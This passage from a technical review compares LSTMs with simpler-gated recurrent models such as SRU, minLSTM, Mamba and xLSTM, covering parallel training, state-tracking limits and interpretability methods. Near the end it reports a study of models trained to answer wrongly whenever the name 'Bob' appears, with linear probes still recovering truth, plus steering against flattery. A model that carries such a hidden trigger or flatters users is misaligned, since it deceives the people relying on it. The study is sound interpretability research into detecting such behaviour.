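| Token-only candidate | 80.5 | 76.0 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
| Token-only candidate, no output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| Token-only candidate and gates | 83.3 | 82.9 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
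| No gates | 140.9 | 126.1 | 73.3 | 66.5 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

Removing the hidden state from the candidate reduced performance little or not at all, and improved both language models. These networks could still use context because their gates depended on the hidden state. Each gate is a kind of simple recurrent network, so a word's weight in the sum can vary with the words around it even though its candidate is fixed. Levy and colleagues therefore call the gates "versatile recurrent models" in their own right, not just a way to keep training signals from fading.

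The model without any coupling had a perplexity of 82.9 in the large configuration, only 4.1 above the LSTM. This difference understates the effect of removing the hidden state from the gates, because simplifying the candidate alone had lowered the perplexity by 2.8. The two models with the simple candidate, which differ only in their gates, are 6.9 points apart, or 9 per cent. That gap is 2.8, or about 3.5 per cent, in the medium configuration, and ranges from 0 to 1.6 points on the other tasks. Removing the gates and the memory cell worsened the results far more. Levy and colleagues conclude that the most important part of an LSTM is the additive connection in its memory cell.

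The experiments used training settings tuned for LSTMs, which if anything favours the full LSTM. But the paper reports the variation between runs only for the LSTM, so small differences between the reduced models may be due to chance.

The networks also had more than one layer, so token-only gates above the first layer could still depend on earlier words through the output of the layer below. The parser and the translation system used stacked LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions. In the translation system, Levy and colleagues replaced only the part that reads the source sentence. The experiments therefore show that a network can work without the hidden-state link inside each layer, but not that it can work without context-dependent gates.

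### Why removing the link allows parallel training

Most interest in token-only gates comes from speed. Graphics processors are fast because they do many calculations at once, but an LSTM can't compute $f_t$ until it has $h_{t-1}$. A sequence of 4,096 tokens therefore takes 4,096 successive steps.

If the gates and the candidate depend only on the layer's inputs, the network can compute them for all positions at the same time. What remains is the memory update, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + u_t$, where $u_t = i_t \odot g_t$ is the new content. Two successive updates combine into one of the same form:

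$$c_t = (f_t \odot f_{t-1}) \odot c_{t-2} + (f_t \odot u_{t-1} + u_t)$$

Suppose one step multiplies the memory by 0.5 and adds 0.4, and the next multiplies it by 0.9 and adds 0.1. Together they multiply it by 0.45 and add 0.46, whatever its value was before. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. This procedure, the parallel scan, needs 12 rounds for 4,096 tokens.

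If the gates still read the hidden state, the factor 0.9 would depend on the memory left by the first step, and the two steps would no longer reduce to one multiplication and one addition. *Simple Recurrent Units for Highly Parallelizable Recurrence*, which introduced one of the faster designs, describes another obstacle. The full recurrent matrix mixes the entries of the state, so no entry can start the next step until all the others have finished the current one.

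### Designs with simpler gates

The quasi-recurrent network, which Poerner and colleagues used for comparison with LSTMs, comes from Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016), in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*. If it computes its gates from a window of two tokens, the forget gate is

$$f_t = \sigma(W^1_f x_{t-1} + W^2_f x_t)$$

On Penn Treebank, a two-layer network of this kind reached a perplexity of 79.9, against 82.0 for an LSTM of about the same size. Bradbury and colleagues suggest that the network may have done better because its lower capacity keeps it from memorising the training text. Memorisation is a serious problem on a dataset this small. The same effect may have helped the reduced models of Levy and colleagues. If so, their results on Penn Treebank would understate how much the coupling helps when training data are plentiful.

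The simple recurrent unit, or SRU, keeps a small part of the link. In the version that *Simple Recurrent Units for Highly Parallelizable Recurrence* (2017) presents, the forget gate is

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + v_f \odot c_{t-1} + b_f)$$

The vector $v_f$ connects each memory entry to its own gate, like a peephole, so each entry can be computed independently of the others, though still one time step after another. *FastFusionNet* (2019), which describes a question-answering system, presents a different form of the SRU whose gates depend only on $x_t$, so "SRU" can refer to either design.

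The SRU paper compares these models on film-review sentences. A two-layer LSTM got 88.1 per cent right. A quasi-recurrent network with a window of one token, whose gates depend only on the current token within each layer, got 88.2. It got 88.9 with a highway connection, which passes part of a layer's input straight to its output. The SRU, which also has this connection, got 89.2, so letting each gate depend on its own memory entry made hardly any difference. Training took 2,409 seconds for the LSTM, 371 for the quasi-recurrent network with the highway connection, and 320 for the SRU.

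Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, went further and reduced the LSTM to three equations and a sum, the minLSTM:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + b_f) \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + b_i) \qquad \tilde{h}_t = W_h x_t + b_h$$

$$h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The minLSTM has no output gate, no tanh and no separate cell state. In one version, $f_t$ and $i_t$ are rescaled to add up to 1. The minGRU instead uses a single gate $z_t$ and its complement. A training step was 235 times faster with the minLSTM than with the LSTM for sequences of 512 tokens, and 1,361 times faster for 4,096 tokens, but Feng and colleagues wrote both models in ordinary code, without the optimised routines that an LSTM would normally use. The SRU was 5 to 9 times faster than an optimised LSTM.

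They also tested how far extra layers make up for gates that don't read the previous hidden state. In the selective copying task, a network has to remember relevant tokens that appear at varying positions among irrelevant ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Layers | minLSTM | minGRU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6 | 37.0 |
| 2 | 85.7 | 96.8 |
| 3 | 96.0 | 99.5 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the jump in accuracy to the context that the gates receive from the layer below. They had only older graphics processors with 16 GB of memory, and they tested language modelling on the works of Shakespeare, one character at a time. The minimal networks did about as well on that test as a transformer and Mamba. None of the paper's main accuracy tests includes an ordinary LSTM, so the results show that the minimal networks can compete with newer designs, but not whether simplifying the gates loses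 any accuracy.

Mamba, from Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, reaches a similar update from a different starting point. It belongs to the state-space models, whose new state is a linear function of the old one. Earlier models of this type used the same update at every step and therefore couldn't keep one token and ignore another. Gu and Dao made the update depend on the current input through a step size $\Delta_t$. Take a single memory entry with its fixed parameters set to −1 and 1, and let $z_t$ be a weighted sum of the current input. Their formulas then give

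$$\Delta_t = \ln(1 + e^{z_t}) \qquad h_t = e^{-\Delta_t} h_{t-1} + (1 - e^{-\Delta_t})\, x_t$$

Since $e^{-\Delta_t} = 1 - \sigma(z_t)$, this is the same as

$$h_t = (1 - \sigma(z_t))\, h_{t-1} + \sigma(z_t)\, x_t$$

In Mamba, the step size does the job of the LSTM's forget and input gates. A large step size replaces the memory with the current input, and a small one preserves the memory. Unlike the LSTM's gates, the step size does not depend on the previous state. Gu and Dao report that a Mamba language model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

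*xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova, Hochreiter and colleagues, 2024) revises the LSTM itself, using two kinds of block. The mLSTM stores a matrix instead of a vector and has no connection from the hidden state to the gates, so it can train in parallel. The sLSTM keeps the recurrent weights into the gates and the candidate, but only within groups of memory entries, and has to run in sequence. With specially written code, the sLSTM was usually less than twice as slow as the mLSTM.

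Pöppel and colleagues kept the sLSTM because its hidden-state link lets a network track a changing situation, which is necessary for evaluating a computer program. One of their configurations has 42 mLSTM blocks, which lack this link, and 6 sLSTM blocks. Feng and colleagues note that the version with only mLSTM blocks did about as well, and sometimes better, which suggests that ordinary language modelling makes little use of the link.

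### A task that needs the previous state

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three cups and then swaps the cups. The ball's final position depends on the order of the swaps. If the ball starts at position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 takes it to position 3. The same swaps in the opposite order take it to position 2.

A network could store the ball's position in three memory entries, one per position, with a 1 where the ball is and 0 elsewhere. If the gates and candidate depend only on the current token, the instruction "swap 1 and 2" always changes the first entry from its old value $c$ to $fc + w$, with the same $f$ and $w$ each time. The table shows how the first entry must change.

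| Ball before the swap | First entry before | First entry after |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0 |

$w$ has to be 1 if the ball was at position 2 and 0 if it was at position 3. No values of $f$ and $w$ satisfy both conditions, because the first entry's new value depends on the second entry. In an LSTM, the recurrent weights supply information about the second entry.

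Another encoding or more layers might still solve the problem for three cups. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) defines the general task as finding the single rearrangement that results from applying a sequence of rearrangements in turn. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved a limit for five objects that holds for every encoding. Their proof covers models with a fixed update and models that, like Mamba, only multiply each memory entry by its own factor before adding new content.

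They show that circuits of constant depth can compute everything these models compute, however long the input, because a long product of such updates splits into separate products of ordinary numbers, which can be evaluated in a highly parallel way. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Composing rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If the two classes differ, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, then no such model with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-object problem for sequences of every length. Feng and colleagues' remedy of stacking layers would then have a limit, since longer sequences would eventually require more layers. Transformers would have the same limit, whereas a recurrent network with one nonlinear layer can solve the problem.

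The result concerns the worst case, but Merrill and colleagues show that some familiar tasks contain the five-object problem, such as tracking a chess game when each move is given only by its starting and target squares. They also tested three artificial tasks, each with 60 possible elements to combine, to find the fewest layers that gave over 90 per cent accuracy. A simple recurrent network needed one layer at every sequence length. When the order of the elements mattered, transformers, Mamba and an earlier state-space model needed more layers as the sequences grew.

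The two state-space models needed more layers even on one order-dependent task that lies within TC⁰. A solution may be hard to learn, or the models may be weaker than the theory requires. Both did at least as well as the transformer on the order-dependent tasks, often with fewer layers than it needed.

### Richer updates without the hidden state

State tracking doesn't require the gates to depend on the hidden state. Merrill and colleagues give one alternative, in which the current token selects a full matrix that multiplies the old state. For the cups, the instruction "swap 1 and 2" would select

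$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which moves the content of the first entry into the second and the reverse. The matrix depends only on the token, but it lets entries exchange their contents. In the experiments, one layer with updates of this type learned all three tasks at every length, just as the simple recurrent network did.

The parallel scan still works, because two matrices can be multiplied into one. But multiplying full matrices takes a lot of computation, and Merrill and colleagues warn that long products of them may make training signals vanish or explode. Researchers have therefore looked for matrices that need less computation but still mix the entries. *M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these attempts.

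According to Mishra and colleagues, Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that models whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues can't determine whether a count is odd or even. The quotation cell example ran into the same obstacle, because a single entry that switches between two values needs a forget factor of −1. A model that allows negative factors can start with a memory of 1, multiply it by −1 at each "a", and use the sign to tell whether the count is odd or even, without any hidden-state link.

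Negative eigenvalues also help with swaps. The matrix $A$ above is a reflection, which reverses one direction of the state and leaves the others unchanged:

$$A = I - 2uu^{\top} \qquad u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1, 0)^{\top}$$

A reflection needs only the vector $u$, so it takes much less computation than an arbitrary matrix. Siems and colleagues (2025) multiply several reflections in each step, and Mishra and colleagues report that $k-1$ of them are enough to handle rearrangements of $k$ objects. This fits the cups example, since any rearrangement of $k$ objects takes at most $k-1$ swaps. Terzić and colleagues (2025) instead use matrices with mostly zero entries. Mishra and colleagues object that stable training requires a limit on the size of the matrix at every step.

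### Large models in 2026

Large language models that use recurrent layers usually combine them with attention. Mishra and colleagues describe this as a common strategy in production models, such as Jamba from AI21 Labs and Nemotron-H from Nvidia. The recurrent layers keep a state of fixed size and run efficiently on long texts, while the attention layers can retrieve exact details from earlier. The recurrent layers in such models typically have token-only gates.

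Mishra and colleagues' M2RNN layer restores part of the dependence on the previous state. A nonlinear function mixes the entries of that state at each step, but the forget gate depends only on the current input. In Levy and colleagues' best language model, by contrast, the gates depend on the hidden state and the candidate does not. In hybrids with 7 billion parameters, M2RNN layers lowered perplexity by 0.4 to 0.5 compared with Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent layer, while using a state one third as large. Replacing a single recurrent layer in an existing hybrid with an M2RNN layer brought similar gains in accuracy and slowed training only slightly.

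Mishra and colleagues argue that older recurrent networks fell behind mainly because their state was small, not because of their nonlinear link. Doubling the size of an LSTM's state quadruples its recurrent weights, so the state stays small, whereas newer layers store a whole matrix. In their tests, nonlinear networks with ordinary vector states scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet at retrieving information from real text.

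The practical reason for dropping the link has weakened too, because nonlinear recurrences can now train in parallel. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, treat the whole sequence as one system of equations and solve it by Newton's method. They start from a guess for the state at every position. Write $F$ for one step of the network, as before, and $J_t$ for its derivatives with respect to the old state, computed at the guess. The improved states then satisfy

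$$s_t^{\text{new}} = F(s_{t-1}^{\text{guess}}, x_t) + J_t\,(s_{t-1}^{\text{new}} - s_{t-1}^{\text{guess}})$$

The equation is linear in the new states, and everything else in it is already known, so a parallel scan can solve it for all positions. The new states then become the next guess. In theory the procedure may need as many rounds as there are tokens, which would make it useless, but Danieli and colleagues found that three rounds were enough for their networks. The method was up to 665 times faster than running the same steps in sequence.

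They used it to train variants of the LSTM and the GRU with about 7 billion parameters. Mamba-2 had the lowest perplexity, at 8.62, followed by the LSTM variant at 9.16, the GRU variant at 9.19 and a transformer at 9.55. In a separate test, single-layer models had to determine whether a count was odd or even. Both variants were always right, while Mamba-2 and the transformer were near chance.

But these variants differ from ordinary LSTMs and GRUs. The scan has to multiply the matrices $J_t$, and if they are full, the computation grows with the cube of the state's size. Danieli and colleagues therefore let each gate entry depend only on its own unit's past. In a layer with 168 units, each recurrent matrix would have 168 weights instead of 28,224. Separate layers mix the units afterwards. The gates still depend on the previous hidden state, but one unit can no longer control another's gates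 within the layer, as unit 1150 seemed to do in the agreement network. The synthetic tests didn't include rearrangements, where units have to exchange information.

Mishra and colleagues consider this restriction a substantial loss. They add that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a new design will need, so running the network in sequence may be faster. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) found that Newton's method and some approximations that need less computation worked well on GRUs with random weights. On the five-object problem with linear updates, Newton's method needed one round because its linear approximation is exact in that case.

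*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) cautions that these methods can work poorly when a network is close to instability, where small differences between states begin to grow. It also cautions that they reproduce the original network exactly, so an LSTM trained in parallel still has vanishing and exploding training signals.

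## Whether models with simpler gates are easier to explain

If LSTMs are hard to explain because their gates depend jointly on the previous hidden state and the current token, networks with less of this coupling should be easier to explain. Some researchers have changed the LSTM to make it easier to explain. Others have tried to explain Mamba and similar models, whose designers simplified the gates for speed. The simpler networks allow clearer accounts of what each token contributed. But a token can still act by scaling the content of other tokens, and stacking layers brings back much of the dependence on context.

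### LSTMs built for relevance propagation

In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues proposed three LSTMs that suit LRP, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network. In the first, only the candidate reads the token, and only the gates read the previous hidden state:

$$g_t = \sigma(W_g x_t + b_g) \qquad i_t = \sigma(V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \qquad o_t = \sigma(V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

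$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \varphi(c_t)$$

Here $\varphi$ is an activation function that is zero at zero. There is no forget gate, so the memory keeps everything at full strength. The candidate uses a sigmoid instead of tanh, so contributions are never negative and can't cancel each other the way they did when LRP failed on Hao's letter counter. A memory that can only grow tends to drift upwards, so the candidate and the input gate have negative biases that keep them small by default.

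The second design also drops the output gate. The third has no gates and only adds up the candidates. If each candidate depends only on the current token, the sum is the same for any order of the tokens, unless the tokens carry information about their position. The third design is then easy to explain partly because it can do so little with context. The first two keep the coupling, since their gates depend only on the previous hidden state.

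Arras and colleagues had reinforcement learning in mind, where a program called an agent learns from rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the agent can't easily work out which actions earned it. One remedy is to train an LSTM to predict the final reward and then use an attribution method to divide the prediction among the steps. The agent can then learn from each step's share as if it were an immediate reward. Ideally, later steps don't change an earlier step's contribution, so the second design has no forget gate or output gate.

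They tested this design on a game in which an agent moves left or right along a line. The agent must pick up a moneybag and then as many coins as it can, and coins picked up before the moneybag don't count. The trained LSTM stored the moneybag in memory, and this stored value opened the input gate of a coin counter. With the signal-takes-all rule, LRP assigned the moneybag no relevance, because it acted through a gate. The proportional and half-each rules did assign it relevance, although both had failed even at addition in a standard LSTM. Some relevance stayed inside the network instead of reaching the inputs, mainly at the first step's input gate.

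Suppose the agent picks up the moneybag and then three coins, for a reward of 3. If each coin adds 1 to the counter, signal-takes-all gives each coin 1 and the moneybag 0. Shapley values give the moneybag 1.5 and each coin 0.5, because a coin and the moneybag earn nothing without each other. An agent that learned from the signal-takes-all scores would have no reason to fetch the moneybag. So restricting the network to one kind of gate to make it easier to explain did not settle how to credit a token that acts through a gate. The experiment compared only the explanations. It did not measure how well an agent learns from them or how much the restrictions reduced accuracy.

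### A network whose contributions add up exactly

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, went further and removed every gate and activation function from the recurrence. Each possible token has its own matrix $A_x$ and its own vector $b_x$, and the token selects which ones the network applies:

$$h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

This is the kind of update that Merrill and colleagues later used to track rearrangements with one layer. After three tokens, leaving out the learned initial state, it gives

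$$h_3 = A_{x_3} A_{x_2} b_{x_1} + A_{x_3} b_{x_2} + b_{x_3}$$

The second term depends on the second and third tokens but not on the first. In general, each term here depends only on its own token and the ones after it. In an LSTM, earlier tokens could also change a term through the gates and the candidate. The scores before the softmax are a linear function of the state, so they divide among the tokens in the same way.

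For example, when a network that predicts text one character at a time has read "annual reve", the terms from "reve" alone favour "r" as the next letter, as in "reverse". Adding the terms from "annual" changes the prediction to "n", as in "revenue". Foerster and colleagues can also add up the terms of all the letters in a word to get the word's contribution to a later prediction.

The table compares the network with LSTMs by average uncertainty, in bits, about the next character or pair, where lower is better. The network's score of 1.58 bits is about the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely characters.

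| Text and approximate number of parameters | Switched network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia characters, 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Wikipedia characters, 1.28 million | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Wikipedia character pairs, 1.3 million | 3.55 | 3.4 |
| Billion Word Benchmark, 41 million (LSTM 44 million) | 1.36 | 1.1 |

On the Wikipedia text, the loss in accuracy disappeared once the network was large enough, but on the more varied Billion Word text, the switched network was clearly worse. The Wikipedia text has only 27 characters, so the network needs 27 matrices. With character pairs it needs 729, and each matrix has to be much smaller to keep the total number of weights the same. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and the 216 units of the best character network, it would need about 2.3 billion weights.

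Writing a score as an exact sum of word terms doesn't determine which word an interaction should be attributed to. Suppose "good" always adds 1 to a sentiment score and "bad" always subtracts 1. If "not good" scores −1 and "not bad" scores 1, the term for "not" must be −2 before "good" and 2 before "bad". The term for "not" then contains the whole interaction, whereas in the LSTM's unrolled sum the term for "good" could contain it.

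The decomposition gives no credit to a token that acts only through its matrix. For example, the odd-or-even counter from earlier only multiplies its memory by −1 at each "a", so the decomposition credits the whole output to the initial state and none to the letters. This is arithmetically exact, but it doesn't show which letters mattered.

The benefit of simpler gates is clearer when explaining mechanisms. Foerster and colleagues trained a network of 35 units to track how deeply two types of bracket were nested, from 0 to 5 levels, and to report each depth one step late. Because the network's update has no activation functions, they could rotate the state into new coordinates without changing what the network computes. In suitable coordinates, 12 dimensions held the current depths, 12 held the reported depths, and the other 11 had no noticeable effect. The matrix for an opening square bracket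 raised the square-bracket depth by one and left the round-bracket depth unchanged. This explanation covers the network's behaviour for every input without using token scores.

### A shortcut to earlier inputs

Input-cell attention, from Ismail and colleagues, addresses the fading of saliency in LSTMs and leaves the coupling in place. At each step, the LSTM's input is no longer just $x_t$ but a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X_t$, the weights and the mixture are

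$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\big) \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Each row of $A_t$ gives one mixture. In the experiments, the LSTM received the average of the rows. The gates and the candidate still depend on the previous hidden state, but an early input now also has a short path to the final step.

In the tests with noise and a known signal, an ordinary LSTM's saliency barely overlapped with the signal. Ismail and colleagues also tried the more usual attention, which takes a weighted mixture of the hidden states at the end. The table shows percentage accuracy and the overlap between saliency and the data.

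| Position of the signal | Attention to hidden states: accuracy | Overlap | Input-cell attention: accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 100.0 | 0.048 | 100.0 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 100.0 | 0.048 | 100.0 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100.0 | 0.045 | 100.0 | 0.110 |
| Different in each sequence | 100.0 | 0.060 | 77.6 | 0.104 |

Input-cell attention roughly doubled the overlap but was less accurate when the signal moved around, a setting in which the ordinary LSTM was at chance, with 49.1 per cent. The shortcut has to exist throughout the sequence to keep saliency from fading. When only the last ten steps had it, saliency lasted longer than in an ordinary LSTM but still faded.

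On the brain scans, removing the tenth of features with the highest saliency lowered the modified network's accuracy by 9.5 per cent, so saliency identified features the network relied on. Yet this network has more routes from token to output than an ordinary LSTM, because each token can now enter the gates at every later step. Small changes survive better over time, but saliency gives no more information than before about how tokens interact.

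### Reading Mamba as attention

Mamba's gates don't read the hidden state, so unrolling one of its layers gives a sum much like that of Foerster and colleagues. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write the output of one channel at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\Big) B_j$$

where $A_k$ scales the memory, $B_j$ scales the new input and $C_i$ reads the memory out. The numbers $\alpha_{ij}$ form a matrix with the same layout as a transformer's attention weights, so methods for explaining transformers can use it. The weight on $x_j$ depends on the inputs from $j$ to $i$ but not on those before $j$.

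*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* estimates that Mamba has about a thousand times as many such matrices as a transformer. *LaTIM* (2025) gives the example of a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers of 1,024 channels each. That makes 49,152 matrices for a single input, too many to inspect by hand. Ali and colleagues average the matrices over the channels of each layer and then multiply the layers' averages together, a procedure called attention rollout. Their other method weights the matrices by gradients, so that the scores refer to one class.

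The formula covers only the recurrence, but a Mamba layer also has a short convolution, which mixes each input with a few earlier ones, and a second branch that multiplies the output. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) includes these parts in the matrix and extends the approach to Griffin and RWKV, two other recurrent language models.

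They tested the scores on image classifiers that read each image as a sequence of patches. The test hides pixels in order of their scores and averages the classifier's accuracy as the hidden share rises from 10 to 90 per cent. Accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are hidden first and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones are. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, for the gradient-weighted methods.

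| Model and matrix | Highest scores hidden first (lower is better) | Lowest scores hidden first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, recurrence only | 16.6 | 39.6 |
| Mamba, whole layer | 11.4 | 51.3 |
| Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 |

An explanation that covers only Mamba's gated memory misses much of what a layer does. When Wolf and colleagues left the convolution out of their explanation, the overlap between the highlighted region and the labelled object fell from 62.5 to 50.6 per cent. Leaving out the second branch reduced the overlap to 55.8 per cent.

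The scores in the table don't establish that Mamba is easier to explain than a transformer. Ali and colleagues warn against using them to compare models, because the tests compare explanation methods on one model. They suspect, for instance, that Mamba is simply more sensitive to blacked-out patches. The image tests also don't include an LSTM.

### Relevance in Mamba

The matrix $\alpha$ gives the exact output for the input it was computed from, but changing a token also changes the matrix. Reading $\alpha_{ij}$ as the effect of token $j$ means holding $A$, $B$ and $C$ fixed, even though they depend partly on token $j$. MambaLRP also treats these parameters as constants.

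Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They removed the input's features step by step and tracked the score of the predicted class, once starting with the most relevant features and once with the least relevant. Their metric is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better and random relevance scores give about zero.

| Method | Film reviews, Mamba with 130 million parameters | Images, small vision Mamba |
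|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, recurrence only | 1.19 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| MambaLRP without the constant parameters | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Letting relevance flow through the parameters removed most of MambaLRP's benefit. Dropping either of its other two special rules, for the activation function and the second branch, reduced the benefit much less. This resembles the LSTM results, where signal-takes-all did best on most tests. But Mamba's parameters don't depend on the hidden state in the same layer, so it is hard to credit tokens for setting gates even without that dependence.

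The last row doesn't prove that the tokens' effect on the parameters is unimportant. When the parameters aren't treated as constants, the method counts this effect in a way that breaks conservation, and a better rule might count it usefully. But removing a word from the input also changes the parameters, so the test measures the word's influence through both its content and the parameters. MambaLRP did well on the test while ignoring the influence through the parameters, which suggests that the tokens' content carried most of the information needed to rank them in these tasks.

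MambaLRP can also find evidence far back in a text. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey at eleven depths among repeated filler sentences and asked a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to retrieve it. MambaLRP gave the highest relevance to the tokens at the passkey's position. In documents of up to 8,192 tokens, the most relevant tokens were mostly among the last few, but some were spread throughout the text.

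### How context returns through depth

So far, the sums describe one layer at a time. Take two layers whose gates read only their current input, and write $u_t$ for the output of the first layer and $c_t$ for that of the second:

$$u_t = f(x_t) \odot u_{t-1} + i(x_t) \odot g(x_t)$$

$$c_t = f'(u_t) \odot c_{t-1} + i'(u_t) \odot g'(u_t)$$

The first layer's gates depend only on the current token. The second layer's gates depend only on $u_t$, but $u_t$ contains what the first layer has stored from all the tokens so far. An earlier token can therefore open or shut a gate in the second layer, even though neither layer has recurrent weights into its gates.

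This is enough to reproduce the earlier two-token example, in which the first token nearly shut the input gate for the second. Let one entry of the first layer store 0.664 when the first token arrives and keep it in full at the second step. Other entries pass on the current token. If the second layer's input gate gives the stored entry a weight of −6, and the second token and the bias contribute 2 as before, then

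$$i'_2 = \sigma(2 - 6 \times 0.664) = 0.121$$

With the example's other values in the second layer, the final memory is again 0.817 and the interaction −0.608.

Trained networks seem to make use of this, since a second layer greatly improved the minimal networks of Feng and colleagues at selective copying.

Explanations that treat each layer's matrix as fixed miss this kind of influence. If the first layer computes $u = H_1(x)\,x$ and the second computes $y = H_2(u)\,u$, rollout scores the tokens with the product $H_2 H_1$, which leaves out how $x$ changed $H_2$. In the example, with both layers' gates held fixed, the first token gets 0.720 and the second gets 0.097, the same scores as in the LSTM's unrolled sum. Averaging over channels before multiplying loses more detail, because the product no longer shows which channel of the first layer fed which channel of the second.

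However, depth restores only part of what simpler gates remove. In an LSTM, a token's influence can pass through a new gate at every step, and each gate can affect the next. In the two-layer network, it can pass through gates in only two layers, however long the text is. Suppose each layer's memory has one entry and neither layer has an output gate. A change in the first layer's memory can then reach the second layer's memory 20 steps later by 63 routes, because it can move up at any one of 21 positions, through the forget gate, the input gate or the candidate. An LSTM with one memory entry has more than a trillion routes over the same 20 steps.

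This advantage depends on having few layers. A stack of 48 such layers has more than $10^{39}$ routes from the first layer's memory to the last layer's memory 20 steps later. Simple gates therefore don't guarantee a short explanation in a network as deep as a modern language model, although, as with an LSTM, we can't tell from the number of routes alone how hard the stack is to explain.

### The comparison with transformers

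A transformer has no recurrence, but its attention weights depend on context even within one layer. The softmax makes the weights at each position add up to 1, so adding a token reduces the weights of the others. If two tokens each have an attention score of 1, each gets a weight of 0.5. Adding a third token with a score of 3 reduces both weights to 0.11 and gives the third a weight of 0.79. In layers above the first, the scores and the vectors being weighted also depend on the information from other tokens that lower layers have mixed in.

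Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a transformer's predictions. Both papers on Mamba's hidden attention cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation* and accept that attention isn't an explanation in itself, but they defend the matrices as raw material for other methods. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues are more critical. They say explanations based on attention are often unreliable, because a high weight on a position need not mean that the corresponding input mattered. Rewriting a recurrent layer as attention lets researchers apply transformer methods to it, but the same objection then applies.

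### Tools that don't trace tokens

Some interpretability tools avoid the problem by examining what a network's activations represent, not which token produced them. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three such tools on Mamba and RWKV in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*

Steering adds a vector to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. The vector is the average difference between activations on examples with and without the behaviour. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. For some behaviours, such as flattering the user, it had almost no effect in either model.

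Researchers can also steer a recurrent model by changing its state, which summarises everything the model has read so far. Paulo and colleagues computed a vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to RWKV's state once, just before the response. The model then responded with a story about dogs, written in French. Steering both the state and the activations had less effect than the two separate effects added together, possibly because changing the activations already changes the state.

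The tuned lens uses a small trained map at each layer to turn that layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

The third tool was linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Paulo and colleagues trained eleven versions of Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes trained on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt still separated true from false on hard questions with "Bob". They scored over 70 per cent, where chance is 50. The transformer gave similar results.

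These results provide little evidence about the coupling, because none of the three tools requires separating a gate's effect from that of the content it scales. The tuned lens, for example, relies mainly on residual connections, through which each layer adds its output to a running total. Stacked LSTM layers can have these connections too, so the lens might also work on them, but Paulo and colleagues tested only the newer designs.
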